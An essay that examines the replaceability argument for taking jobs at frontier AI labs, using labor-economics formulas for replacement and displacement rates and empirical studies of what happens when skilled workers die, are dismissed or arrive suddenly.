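# Testing the Replaceability Argument for Working at Frontier AI Labs

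## The replaceability argument and the claims inside it

According to the replaceability argument, a person who takes a job makes less difference than the work itself suggests, because somebody else would have taken the job and done much the same. 80,000 Hours, which advises people who want to do good through their careers, made this one of its key ideas when it started. Its article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) illustrates the argument with a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. Taking the job does not save 100 extra lives, because another surgeon would probably have filled the post. The same reasoning applies to harm, and people now use it to defend working at frontier AI labs, the companies that train models at or near the limit of what AI can currently do.

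An engineer might have an offer from one of these labs to make the training of large models faster and cheaper. She fears that developing more powerful AI sooner could do great harm, and she would rather not contribute to it. But the lab has many other applicants, and several competitors are working on the same thing. She reasons that somebody will do this work whether or not she does, so she may as well take the job.

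Her reasoning contains three claims:

- **The hiring claim:** if she turns the offer down, the lab will hire someone else to do the same job.
- **The rivals claim:** if the whole lab held back, its rivals would do the work.
- **The permission claim:** it is therefore permissible for her to take the job.

The hiring claim is about one vacancy and the rivals claim is about a whole industry, so either can be true without the other. If two hundred people nearly as good as the engineer have applied, and no other company has enough computing power to train the model, her refusal will hardly affect the lab, but the work would stop if the lab decided to stop. If instead only a dozen people have her skill, and six competitors are a few months behind the lab, her post stays empty and the lab slows down, but if the whole lab shut, another company would release much the same model later in the year.

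The permission claim is a moral judgment, and neither prediction settles it. Someone may be free to take the job even if nobody could replace her and nobody would imitate the lab, provided the work does more good than harm. The job may also be wrong even if both predictions are exactly right. 80,000 Hours pointed out that if a hitman is about to shoot someone, it is still wrong for you to shoot that person first. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014), the philosopher William MacAskill grants for argument's sake that Bernard Williams's chemist has strong reason to refuse a job making chemical weapons, even though a keener colleague would take it. But he denies that many ordinary careers are like that. The engineer can infer permission from the two predictions only if she also assumes that the only harm that counts against her is harm that would not have happened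 without her.

### Frontier labs and the harm people fear from them

There is no official list of frontier labs. As of December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead the field. Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, tracks the computing power of those three, Meta Superintelligence Labs and Elon Musk's xAI (now called SpaceXAI). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies' safety practices twice a year, covers the same five plus Mistral in Europe and Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China. The followers are close enough to make the rivals claim worth taking seriously. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put the best open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, six to seven months behind the closed models in cyber capabilities.

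OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab belong to parent companies that own very large numbers of chips. If a lab that rents its chips held back, a rival could rent the ones it gave up, whereas Google could move its own chips to another use.

Capability work is research, engineering or business work whose main effect is to make AI systems more powerful or bring them sooner. In an Epoch AI analysis of the labs' open positions, sales and related roles made up 31% of openings at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, up from 17% and 18% a year before. Revenue pays for computing power, so a salesperson can face the same question as an engineer. Safety work aims to make AI systems controllable, secure or hard to misuse. The boundary between the two is blurry, because a technique that makes a model follow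 instructions more reliably also makes it easier to sell.

The engineer hesitates for fear that developers will build systems they cannot control, and some people at the labs share that fear. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years working on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, the research on keeping AI systems to human intentions, replied that Coxon was right. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) quotes Hubinger's personal estimate of a better than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. Wright (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders Over AI Safety*, relays anonymous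 interviews in which some researchers want all new model training to stop, while others are confident that people will always be able to control the systems.

Hubinger's number is a judgment about something that has never happened, and many serious researchers put the risk far lower, some at effectively zero. If they are right, the engineer has little harm to justify and does not need the replaceability argument. The argument matters to people who think the work may be very harmful and are considering doing it anyway.

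In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) explained a move from a grant-making foundation to a job helping to design the character of Anthropic's model. Carlsmith gives a double-digit probability that AI destroys humanity's future. Carlsmith thinks the medical and economic benefits do not currently justify that risk, and that the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else may build it instead. But the essay judges the lab and the job separately. It argues that Anthropic is probably good for the world on balance, and that someone can be right to work even at a harmful lab, provided that their own work does good.

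### "No difference" and "better me"

People make the argument in two forms. Kuhn's critical essay *Replaceability arguments are overblown* describes the "no difference" version: an unethical industry has the same effect whether or not you join it. The "better me than someone less careful" version claims more. The engineer expects the marginal hire, the candidate who gets the job only if she does not take it, to do more damage than she would.

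These versions are in tension, because "no difference" requires the engineer and the marginal hire to be alike, while "better me" requires them to differ. She can combine them only by supposing that she is an ordinary engineer but unusually cautious. That is possible, but the lab offered her the job first, presumably because it thought she was the stronger engineer. 80,000 Hours expects the top candidate to outperform the runner-up, sometimes by a lot. If the work is harmful, she will by default do more harm than the marginal hire, and her caution has to offset that extra harm before her taking the job does any good.

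How much difference an employee's caution makes depends on the job. If she makes training 5% cheaper, the effect is the same however worried she is. Caution matters more in jobs that leave room for judgment, such as deciding whether a model is ready for release or whether to report a fault that nobody else has noticed.

Labs make the same argument about themselves. In *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), a document on how its model should think and behave, Anthropic calls its existence a "calculated bet". It reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave the field to developers who care less. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, applies this reasoning to pausing. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the developers with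 the weakest protections would set the pace. For this reason, the company will not commit unilaterally to the safety measures it recommends for the whole industry. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so the passage is a forecast of rivals' behavior.

Coxon described the same belief among researchers, who understand the hazards but continue because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). None of this confirms the rivals claim, because if each of the four labs expects the others to keep going, all of them will, and no one can observe what they would have done if one had stopped.

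### Putting numbers on the difference

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if you act and what would have happened otherwise. If a surgeon saves 100 lives and the next candidate would have saved 90, the surgeon's counterfactual impact is 10 lives. The standard definition of replaceability on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good they can, is the degree to which a role's impact would vary if the next most likely candidate held it. Taken literally, this definition is backwards, because the more the impact would vary, the less replaceable the person is. We can avoid this confusion by using two rates instead.

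The replacement rate is the share of a person's contribution that others would supply if that person didn't take the job. Suppose the engineer would add ten units of progress a year to her lab's models. If she declines and the marginal hire adds seven, the replacement rate is 0.7 and the lab loses three units a year. At a rate of 0, nobody replaces any of her contribution, and at a rate of 1, the lab makes the same progress without her.

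The displacement rate is the fraction of the work one lab gives up that its rivals replace. Suppose a lab cancels a project worth 100 units of progress, and its rivals respond by doing 40 units that they would not otherwise have done. The displacement rate is 0.4, and the field loses 60 units. The rate can also be negative. If the rivals feel less pressure and drop 20 units of their own work, the rate is −0.2 and the field loses 120 units.

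Together the rates give a rough figure for what the engineer's refusal does to the whole field. Write *C* for her contribution, *r* for the replacement rate and *d* for the displacement rate:

effect on the field = *C* × (1 − *r*) × (1 − *d*)

With the numbers above, this is 10 × 0.3 × 0.6, or 1.8 units. The formula assumes that rivals respond to a small shortfall in the same proportion as to a large one, which may well be false, since they may not notice one unfilled position. Under the formula, the "no difference" version holds only if either rate is exactly 1. If both are 0.9, one hundredth of her contribution remains. 80,000 Hours notes that "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm," and whether a hundredth is negligible likewise depends on how bad she thinks the work is.

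The marginal hire may also be leaving another job. *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (Todd, 2012), a thesis on replaceability, criticised the "Simple Analysis", which compares you only with your own replacement, because each replacement leaves a gap that someone else may fill. Suppose the marginal hire leaves a rival lab, where they were adding five units, and the rival replaces them with a newcomer to AI who adds four. The field is now four units short instead of three, before any further response from rivals. If the marginal hire leaves a safety team instead, the engineer's refusal results in less safety work.

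The same arithmetic applies to good work. If the engineer had an offer to do safety work, and the marginal hire would do seven tenths as much, she could claim credit for only the remaining three tenths. Someone who discounts the harm of a capability job in this way but counts the good of a safety job in full is being inconsistent. However, the displacement rate is plausibly lower for safety work. When a lab drops a product, rivals have a reason to step in because they can win its customers, whereas dropping a safety project usually leaves no customers to win.

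### What evidence would count

The most useful evidence about the hiring claim would be how long such posts stay open, how far the runner-up falls short of the first choice, and how a team's output changes after someone leaves without warning. Long queues of near-equal candidates would support the claim. Posts that stay empty for months would count against it, and so would a lab that hires everyone above a fixed standard, because it would have no qualified runner-up to hire instead. An applicant can get a little of this evidence by asking the lab what it would do if she declined, though a recruiter who wants her to accept has reason to slant the answer.

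Evidence on the rivals claim has to come from episodes in which a lab slowed down, withheld a model or suddenly lost people or money. Faster hiring, larger training runs and earlier releases at rival labs would support the claim if the rivals were not already speeding up, which is hard to check because nearly all labs are speeding up nearly all the time. Rivals that also slowed down, or carried on as before, would count against the claim. There are few AI labs and such episodes are rare, so researchers also have to study industries with longer records, such as oil and arms, and decide how far those cases apply to AI.

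A study designed to test the hiring claim is usually a poor test of the rivals claim. The standard method compares a group that lost someone with a similar group that did not, which works only if the loss has no effect on the comparison group. But if the rivals claim is true, other labs gain when one lab loses a researcher, and comparing the labs will overstate the damage to the field. Economists who want to avoid this bias therefore study small teams, or fields in which the groups barely compete, and their results cannot show how Google DeepMind would respond to a pause at OpenAI. Studying a pause by a whole lab has the reverse problem, because the staff stay in place and the pause does not show how easily the lab could replace one of them.

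No measurement of either rate could establish the permission claim, because it also depends on the premise about which harms count against a person. That premise has to be judged by argument, including cases like the hitman's, where nearly everyone agrees that the inevitability of the harm is no excuse. The measurements still matter morally, because an engineer who knew that her refusal would prevent most of the harm would have a strong reason to refuse on almost any moral view. If she knew that it would change nothing, the case against taking the job would have to rest on the moral significance of taking part.

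## What labor economics predicts when one worker stays away

When the engineer turns down her offer, the lab can raise its pay until someone else accepts, or it can hire one fewer person. Across all the companies that want people like her, usually some of each happens. Labor economics gives a way to calculate the proportions, and therefore the replacement rate, from two numbers.

Both numbers are elasticities. The elasticity of labor supply, *e*, is the percentage increase in the number of people willing to do a kind of work when its pay rises by 1%. The elasticity of labor demand, *n*, is the percentage decrease in the number of people employers want when pay rises by 1%. If *e* is 2 and *n* is 0.5, a 1% raise increases the number of people willing to do the work by 2% and reduces the number employers want by 0.5%.

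### From two elasticities to a replacement rate

Suppose 1,000 equally good people do the engineer's kind of work for many competing employers, and she leaves it for another career. At the old pay, employers still want 1,000 people but can find only 999, so they bid against each other and pay rises by a small percentage, *x*.

The raise attracts *e* × *x* percent of 1,000 people, which is 10*ex* people. It also leads employers to give up 10*nx* posts. Pay stops rising when the two changes together close the gap of one person:

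10*ex* + 10*nx* = 1, and so 10*x* = 1 / (*n* + *e*)

Newcomers therefore make up *e* / (*n* + *e*) of the missing worker, and employers do without the other *n* / (*n* + *e*). The size of the market cancels out, so the result is the same for 100 people or 100,000:

replacement rate = *e* / (*n* + *e*)

These fractions are averages, because employers hire whole people. *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (80,000 Hours, 2014) gives an example in which one more worker joins a market and the wage falls from $15.01 to $15.00. If there is a 50% chance that some employer hires an extra person at the lower wage, the newcomer adds half a job on average. Real employers ignore a one-cent change, but if they react only once a thousand people have joined or left, each person still accounts for a thousandth of the effect on average.

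The formula gives very different answers in different markets:

- **A fixed number of posts** (*n* = 0). The replacement rate is 1. Britain has a nearly fixed number of training places for doctors and barristers, so when one student drops out, another gets the place.
- **An employer that hires everyone above a set standard** (*n* very large). The replacement rate is close to 0, because the employer was already hiring everyone good enough.
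- **Scarce specialists** (*e* near 0). The rate is again close to 0, because higher pay cannot quickly produce more people with the skill.
- **Skills that many other industries use** (*e* very large). The rate is close to 1, since a tiny raise draws in people from elsewhere.

In an intermediate case, with *n* = 1 and *e* = 0.25, the replacement rate is 0.25 / 1.25, or 0.2. When the engineer leaves the market of 1,000 people, pay rises by 0.08%, which attracts 0.2 of a worker and leads employers to cut 0.8 of a post.

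Scarcity alone is not enough to produce a low replacement rate, because the rate depends only on the ratio of the two elasticities. If *e* is still 0.25 but employers are very reluctant to leave posts empty, so that *n* is 0.05, the rate rises to 0.83.

### Threshold hiring

Kuhn objected that many firms do not behave like the employers in this model. Jane Street, a trading firm, hires as many qualified people as it can find. Since a new hire there does not keep anyone else out, someone who declines a job leaves the firm one person smaller. Kuhn calls this threshold hiring and grants that it may be irrational, since the firm should probably spend more on recruiting. But if a firm does hire this way, applicants should reason accordingly.

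Paul Christiano, who had published his own analysis of replaceability in 2013, commented on Kuhn's essay and asked how the firm sets its threshold. A firm wants anyone who will earn it more than they cost, and how much a trader earns the firm depends on how crowded the trading business is. When people leave the business, each remaining trader becomes more valuable, and firms gradually lower their thresholds enough to hire someone who would have narrowly missed out. On this view, threshold hiring follows ordinary supply and demand. Todd, commenting on the same essay, estimated that one extra worker adds between 0.2 and 0.8 of a job in a normal market, which puts the replacement rate in the same range.

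Christiano's reply is convincing over several years but much less so over one. If a lab keeps the same hiring standard through this year's interviews, the engineer's refusal leaves it one engineer short this year, and a lower standard makes up part of the loss only later. Someone who thinks the next two years of AI development matter most should therefore expect a lower replacement rate than someone thinking about the next twenty.

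80,000 Hours accepted the exception too. Its example was GiveWell, a charity evaluator that struggled to find people who met its criteria, where taking a job adds nearly one job. It expected such cases to be rare at entry level and more common as people gain specialized skills.

### The quality gap and the replacement chain

So far every worker has been equally good. Let *q* be the replacement's output as a share of the engineer's. If a replacement does 70% as much, *q* is 0.7, and the formula becomes

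replacement rate = *q* × *e* / (*n* + *e*)

With a fixed number of posts, this gives 0.7, as in the earlier example where the engineer adds ten units and the marginal hire adds seven. With *n* = 1 and *e* = 0.25, it gives 0.14.

Some evidence suggests that people drawn into research by higher pay are weaker researchers than those already there. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) used earnings data and a growth model in which workers choose whether to become researchers, and concluded that researchers' average ability fell substantially as the sector expanded. That supports a *q* below 1 for newcomers to research in general, though the runner-up for a lab post may already be an accomplished researcher. The gap between the hire and the runner-up also narrows if interviews are bad at picking out the best candidate, because the runner-up will then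 often be just as good.

Other adjustments raise the rate. A lab can move a colleague onto the engineer's project and leave its least valued work undone. Existing staff may also work longer hours, which a formula based on headcount omits.

The replacement also leaves a post behind. Todd's 2012 thesis called this the "Iteration Effect", and used the name "Sophisticated Analysis" for a calculation that follows every step in the resulting chain of hires. In the earlier example, the chain stopped at the rival lab, where a newcomer to AI took the vacated post and the field ended up four units short. Suppose instead that the rival hires someone from a start-up, who adds the same four units as the newcomer but had been adding three at the start-up. If the start-up then hires a physics graduate who adds two, the field's loss grows to five units, and if it leaves the post empty, to seven.

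A vacancy chain ends when an employer leaves a post empty or hires someone from outside the field. If it ends with an outsider, the field has in effect replaced the engineer with its weakest new recruit and moved other workers between jobs. For AI as a whole, the gap in quality between the engineer and that recruit is therefore the relevant one, and it is often wider than the gap between the first choice and the runner-up.

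How soon an outsider fills the gap depends on how easily people change fields. According to 80,000 Hours, Christiano argued that labor supply is elastic in most narrowly defined industries because skills transfer, which raises the replacement rate. He also pointed out that people do not choose jobs for money alone, and that where workers care strongly about the work itself, as in charities, a small change in pay moves few of them in or out, which lowers the rate. Both effects probably apply to AI research. Many programmers could learn to do useful work there, but the people most excited by the subject have largely joined already, and those who object to it on moral grounds will not come for 5% more pay.

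In response to Kuhn, Todd wrote that 80,000 Hours had never claimed that a person's direct effect in a harmful career is zero. By 2015, in the article that withdrew the simple version of the argument, he conceded that 80,000 Hours had occasionally suggested in its early days that direct impact is typically near zero, and had used this as a partial defense of potentially harmful jobs. It dropped the idea because of unfilled posts, the quality gap and the chain of replacements, all discussed above. Todd apologized, in particular to people whom the argument might have put off taking valuable jobs, and wrote that it "may have been better not to draw attention to it."

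He concluded that no general figure exists for how replaceable people are, and that anyone relying on the argument has to study the particular job.

### Estimates for scientists and computer scientists

80,000 Hours found in 2014 that economists could say little about the elasticities in any one industry. The evidence has since improved, mostly on the supply side.

The older evidence that scientists are in short supply comes from government research budgets. Most spending on research and development (R&D) goes on salaries. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) found from US survey data that federal R&D spending significantly raised scientists' wages, especially those of physicists and aeronautical engineers. If the money mostly raises the pay of existing scientists, few extra people must be responding to it, which means supply is inelastic.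 Goolsbee calculated that earlier studies, by overlooking this, may have overstated the effectiveness of research funding by 30 to 50%.

Later work found more room for the research workforce to expand. The National Interest's *Note to Trump* reports a study that compared industries across rich countries, and firms within France, using changes in defense budgets to isolate the effect of public money. A 10% rise in government-funded R&D led to 4.3% more privately funded R&D, and much of the increase reflected extra employment as well as higher pay. So the supply of researchers to a growing industry is not fixed, even if the total number of scientists changes slowly.

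Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti (2025), in *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction*, estimated *e* more directly. They valued US patents from 1970 to 2019 by the rise in each company's share price when its patents came out, then measured how many more inventors entered a field when patents there became more valuable. A 1% rise in value brought in 0.14% more inventors. The estimate fell from 0.17 before 1996 to 0.07 afterwards, which may reflect increasing specialization. Over ten-year periods it was higher, between 0.12 and 0.3, because students have time to choose a different subject.

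These numbers are uncertain. Inventors receive only part of a patent's value, so their response to a raise in their own pay may be stronger. When the same economists used wage data for research occupations instead, they got 2.57, but with a margin of error so wide that the true figure could be zero. The estimates also vary widely by field. The estimate was 2.27 for electronic circuitry and 0.016 for static stores, a class of computer memory. With *n* = 1, these imply replacement rates of 0.69 and about 0.02.

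Ordinary computer scientists are easier to replace than inventors. *Understanding the Economic Impact of the H-1B Program on the United States* (Bound, Khanna and Morales, 2018) models the internet boom of the 1990s, when US companies hired many foreign programmers on temporary H-1B visas. The estimated supply elasticity was between 1.96 and 2.48, because people moved into computing from other occupations and students switched subjects. In its simulations, every 100 foreign computer scientists who arrived pushed between 33 and 61 Americans into other work.

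A worker's departure has the opposite effect of an arrival, so these figures correspond to replacement rates of 0.33 to 0.61. With the same elasticities, the formula gives 0.33 to 0.71. This agreement only checks the arithmetic, because the simulation makes much the same assumptions about supply and demand as the formula.

The wide range comes from uncertainty about *n*. To measure it, economists need the number of workers to change for reasons unrelated to employers' demand, but companies sponsor H-1B workers because they want them. Bound, Braga and colleagues (2015) therefore tried elasticities of demand from 1.3 to 4.0 in *Recruitment of Foreigners in the Market for Computer Scientists*. If companies had been unable to raise foreign hiring above its 1994 level, the model implies that by 2004 there would have been 7.0 to 13.6% more Americans in computer science but 3.8 to 9.0% fewer computer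 scientists overall, so Americans would have filled only some of the missing places.

Nobody has a good measurement of *n* for researchers either. *Does Monopsony Matter for Innovation?* (Lehr, 2026) uses a growth model of the market for inventors in which R&D spending falls by 1% when its cost rises by 1%, a value taken from earlier research. If *n* is also about 1 for researchers, then an *e* of 0.14 implies that when a researcher leaves, the field recovers only 12% of a worker.

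### Changing labs or leaving the field

All these calculations depend on how broadly one defines the market. One lab can replace a researcher by hiring from another lab, but the labs as a group cannot do that.

Lehr measured how many inventors a single US company would lose if it paid less. On average, a 10% pay cut would drive away about 26% of them, which means the elasticity of supply to one firm is roughly 2.6. Companies with many inventors had more power over their staff, with an elasticity of about 1.5. Smaller companies could hire as many inventors as they wanted at close to the going rate.

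With *n* = 1 and *e* = 1.5, a large company replaces 60% of a missing researcher, compared with 12% in the calculation for the whole field. The two elasticities come from different methods, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the replacements would come from other companies. A manager who says "we filled that post within a month" may be right even if the hire left a post empty elsewhere.

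The effect therefore depends on where the engineer would go instead. If she turns down OpenAI to do the same work at Google DeepMind, the supply of people doing capability work does not change, and the field gains or loses only to the extent that one company uses her better than the other. If she writes software for hospitals, the supply falls by one person and the field-wide formula applies. If she joins a safety team, the formula applies to both capability work and safety work. With *n* = 1 and *e* = 0.25 in both, capability work loses 0.8 of a worker and safety work gains 0.8.

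The same distinction applies to a lab employee who is considering resigning. Moving to a competitor may hurt the old employer badly but do almost nothing to slow AI development.

### What the pay of AI researchers shows

*Attention and Money Is All You Need* links the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census records of their jobs over two decades. The top 1% of publishing scientists in industry now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, five times the gap in 2001. If higher pay could quickly produce more people of this quality, competition from newcomers would have removed much of this gap. Its growth over twenty years is good evidence that *e* is low at the very top.

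Individual offers have been far larger. According to *Why sky high pay for AI researchers is bad* (2026), Meta reportedly offered one researcher, the co-founder of an AI-agent start-up, $250 million over four years. A company should not pay that much if someone at a hundredth of the price would do nearly as well, so the offer implies that Meta saw a very large gap in quality between this researcher and the alternatives, though it could have been wrong.

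Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues argue that established companies hire researchers partly to keep them away from potential competitors, and pay above the competitive wage to do it. They found that fewer new firms appeared in industries where established companies spent more on R&D, especially where researchers were scarce. Defensive hiring could explain this pattern, but so could other causes. To the extent that labs hire defensively, a researcher's pay overstates the output the lab would lose without that person.

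A lab willing to pay $250 million for one person is very reluctant to do without such people, so its *n* is low. With *e* at 0.14 and *n* at 0.1, the replacement rate is 0.58, even though supply is scarce. Some employer must still go short, and it will tend to be one with less money, such as a university.

Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, tracked 150,000 computer science researchers and found a major shift of AI talent to top technology firms between 2005 and 2020. Publishing at AI conferences predicted a move to one of those firms more strongly than a move to a university post. The labs can therefore find replacements among academics, whose published work they can already assess. If a researcher turns down a lab job and the lab hires an academic instead, part of the loss may fall on university research, which the researcher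 may not have meant to harm.

80,000 Hours expected demand for labor to be inelastic in knowledge industries because firms there have little to use in place of people. Frontier labs, however, might use more computing power instead. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated that computing power can readily substitute for research labor in its baseline model, but not in a second model built around frontier experiments. If it can, a lab may leave the engineer's post empty and still get much of the work done, so the drop in headcount would overstate the effect of her refusal.

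### Stars, ordinary engineers and support staff

Star researchers are most like the scarce specialists. Higher pay cannot produce more of them within a few years, and the offers suggest a wide quality gap. A lab can often poach a substitute, but the replacement rate for AI research as a whole is probably well below a half, perhaps near the 0.12 that the patent evidence implies. The effect on progress also depends on how much one researcher contributes, and studies of sudden departures test the quality gap more directly.

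The supply of ordinary engineers is much larger. The estimates from the internet boom suggest that new workers replace between a third and two thirds of the computer scientists who leave, before accounting for differences in quality. Some related skills are in surplus. In late 2025, R&D World reported that Cory Stahle, an economist at the job site Indeed, blamed popular training programs for an oversupply of data scientists just as demand was falling.

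High pay at the labs probably raises the replacement rate for engineers further. *AI Talent Benefits & Compensation Guide 2026* (2026), a recruiting company's guide, cites a Fortune report that OpenAI gives its roughly 4,000 employees an average of $1.5 million in equity a year. That average is a poor guide to a typical engineer's pay, because a few enormous packages can pull it up. But if labs pay engineers far more than they could earn elsewhere, people will queue for the jobs, and when one declines, the lab can call the next without raising its offer. The number of posts is then effectively fixed, and the replacement rate is *q*, which would be 0.8 for an engineer whose runner-up is 80% as good.

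The exception is a lab that practices threshold hiring, meaning it hires everyone who meets its standard. Such a lab may have thousands of applicants and still have no one to hire in the engineer's place if she declines. The number of applicants therefore doesn't show which kind of lab she is dealing with. She needs to know whether the lab rejects people it would be happy to employ. If it does, for lack of budget, chips or managers, someone will probably replace her. If it rejects people only because they fail the interview, her post may well stay empty for the time being.

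Most support staff are easier to replace. Recruiters, accountants, lawyers and salespeople have skills that thousands of companies use, so a small raise will attract plenty of them. 80,000 Hours expected much the same of banking and consulting, where it thought a new entrant adds less than half a job. The chain is also short, because the accountant who takes the post will usually come from a company outside frontier AI, and that company bears the loss. A replacement rate above 0.9 would not be surprising. For a few senior people, such as a sales chief whom large customers trust or a lawyer who understands chip contracts, the calculation is closer to the one for star researchers.

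## What happened when skilled people left or arrived suddenly

The replacement rates in the last section depend on elasticities that economists have measured only roughly for researchers. A more direct test is to look at what happens to a team, employer or field after it loses someone. Ordinary departures make a poor test because people often leave projects that are already failing, which makes the failure look like a result of their leaving. Economists therefore look for natural experiments such as sudden deaths, political dismissals and visa lotteries, which affect one group but not a comparable one for reasons unrelated to how well either was doing.

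Most of these studies compare people or companies that suffered a loss with similar ones that did not. The economists check that the two groups were following parallel trends beforehand, and treat any gap that opens afterwards as the effect of the loss.

### Close collaborators

People who lose a close collaborator recover slowly, if at all. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) used US tax and patent records from 1996 to 2012 to study 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger and the 14,150 people who had shared a patent with one of them. It matched each dead inventor with a living one who had the same birth year and number of patent applications, and used the living inventors' co-inventors as the comparison group. Eight years after a death, the dead inventors' co-inventors earned 4% less than the comparison group, or about $7,000 less a year, and their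 patent output, weighted by how often later patents cited it, was 15% lower.

The gap opened gradually, partly because patents take years to produce and earlier joint work was still yielding results. It came mostly from the loss of future joint work. Averaged over the years after the death, survivors produced about 9% fewer patents, but only about 3% fewer when patents shared with the dead inventor are excluded. The drop was larger for survivors who had shared a larger proportion of their patents with the dead inventor or had worked with them for longer. Jaravel and colleagues conclude that two people become more productive together as they learn how to collaborate, and that neither can take this advantage to a new partner. They call this advantage team-specific capital.

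Each dead inventor left three surviving co-inventors on average. If each produces 9% less, the combined loss is about a quarter of one survivor's output, on top of the dead inventor's own lost output. The replacement-rate formula omits this loss because it compares only the output of the person who leaves with their replacement's.

The loss also depended on how much the dead inventor had earned. When an inventor in the top quarter of earners died, co-inventors in the bottom quarter lost about $6,600 a year. They lost about $2,700 a year when the inventor who died was also in the bottom quarter. Both figures are imprecise. Survivors who had earned more than the dead inventor had no statistically significant loss.

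Eminent scientists affect many more colleagues. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 leading US life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003 while still active in research. They had coauthored papers with 5,267 other medical school faculty, an average of 47 each. The study compared these coauthors with similar coauthors of eminent scientists who lived, giving more weight to papers in frequently cited journals. After the deaths, the coauthors' output fell by 5 to 8%. The drop became statistically significant after three or four years, and the study found no sign of recovery.

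If the loss was spread evenly, 47 coauthors each producing 5 to 8% less would together lose the output of two to four scientists. That could easily exceed what the star would have published alone.

Azoulay and colleagues doubt that lost teamwork explains this. On average, a pair had last published together slightly more than nine years before the death, and close collaborators did not lose significantly more than people who had shared only one or two papers with the star. Coauthors who worked on similar topics lost the most. The stars' influence over research grants didn't seem to explain the losses either, since coauthors of stars with connections to grant committees fared no worse than others. The economists infer that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas. Close collaborators found some substitutes, and their publications without the star rose by about 6%. That estimate is imprecise,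 and the increase made up for only part of what they lost.

A third group of scientists lost coauthors in 1933, when the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically suspect scientists from German universities. *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2012) uses records of every physicist, chemist and mathematician at those universities from 1925 to 1938. According to figures Jaravel and colleagues cite from this work, physicists who lost a coauthor of average quality published 13% less, and chemists 16.5% less. But scientists who had only worked in the same department as a dismissed colleague were no less productive afterwards, even when that colleague had been outstanding.

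Jaravel and colleagues found much the same in companies. Inventors who had the same employer as the dead inventor, but had never shared a patent with them, did no worse after the death. They even patented slightly more, perhaps because they had a better chance of promotion or could use the dead inventor's resources.

### Employers

When an ordinary worker dies unexpectedly, the employer fills most of the gap within a year. Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, searched German social security records from 1980 to 2007 for full-time workers under 65 who died without a hospital stay or a long illness in the previous five years. They found 33,983 such deaths in firms with 3 to 30 full-time employees, and chose small firms because a single death has little visible effect on a large one. They compared each firm with another of the same size and similar pay that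 employed a worker of the same age, sex and education, with similar earnings, who had not died.

Jäger and colleagues counted each firm's staff every 1 July. At the first count after a worker's death, firms had 0.34 fewer workers than the comparison firms. At the second they had 0.12 fewer, and after that the difference was too small to detect. Since deaths happen throughout the year, the first figure is roughly the average shortage over the first twelve months, and the second the average over the next twelve. Together they come to a little under half a year of one person's lost work.

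That is a small loss, but headcount understates it. The firms raised the remaining staff's pay by about 0.6%, and these staff became more likely to stay. Over five years the extra pay came to €4,241 per death, about 13% of the dead worker's annual salary. A firm that could easily hire someone equally good would have no reason to pay its existing workers more. By fitting a model to these figures, Jäger and colleagues estimated that replacing a worker costs between 65% and 278% of a year's salary. Surveys of companies' spending on recruitment and training usually put this cost at about one month's pay.

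The lower estimate allows for the fact that some of the extra pay may have been for longer hours. The economists had no data on the firms' revenue or output, so they could not check directly how much work went undone. Most of the workers had trained through apprenticeships, and the average firm had 14 employees, so these workplaces were very different from an AI lab.

Two other results are closer to the engineer's situation, though the evidence for both is weak. When an ordinary worker died, colleagues' pay rose, but when a manager or a highly skilled worker died, the pay of colleagues in other occupations tended to fall. This suggests that those colleagues were worth less to the firm without the person who had organized or complemented their work. Colleagues' pay also rose more in places where few local employers needed the dead worker's occupation, as one would expect if replacements were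 harder to find there, but the difference was not statistically significant.

An employer's work can suffer badly when it loses many experts at once. Göttingen's mathematics department lost more than half its staff in the Nazi dismissals. Waldinger (2010) noted that universities could not fill most of the vacant posts immediately, and that the affected departments were still weaker at the end of the period studied. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2012) compared the dismissals with the Allied bombing of German university buildings during the war. Losing 10% of a department's scientists reduced its output by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how much departments usually differ. Losing 10% of its facilities reduced output by 0.05. The loss of scientists also did more lasting damage. Waldinger told Clarivate, a research data company, that the dismissals "effectively killed departments,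 even in the very long run."

This is consistent with the finding that the dismissed scientists' departmental colleagues were no less productive. A department can decline even if the remaining scientists produce as much as before, because it has lost the work of those who went and cannot hire anyone as good. The government also decided who could replace the dismissed scientists, and many of the best candidates had fled. A lab that lost half its researchers today could recruit worldwide, so these departments are probably a worst case.

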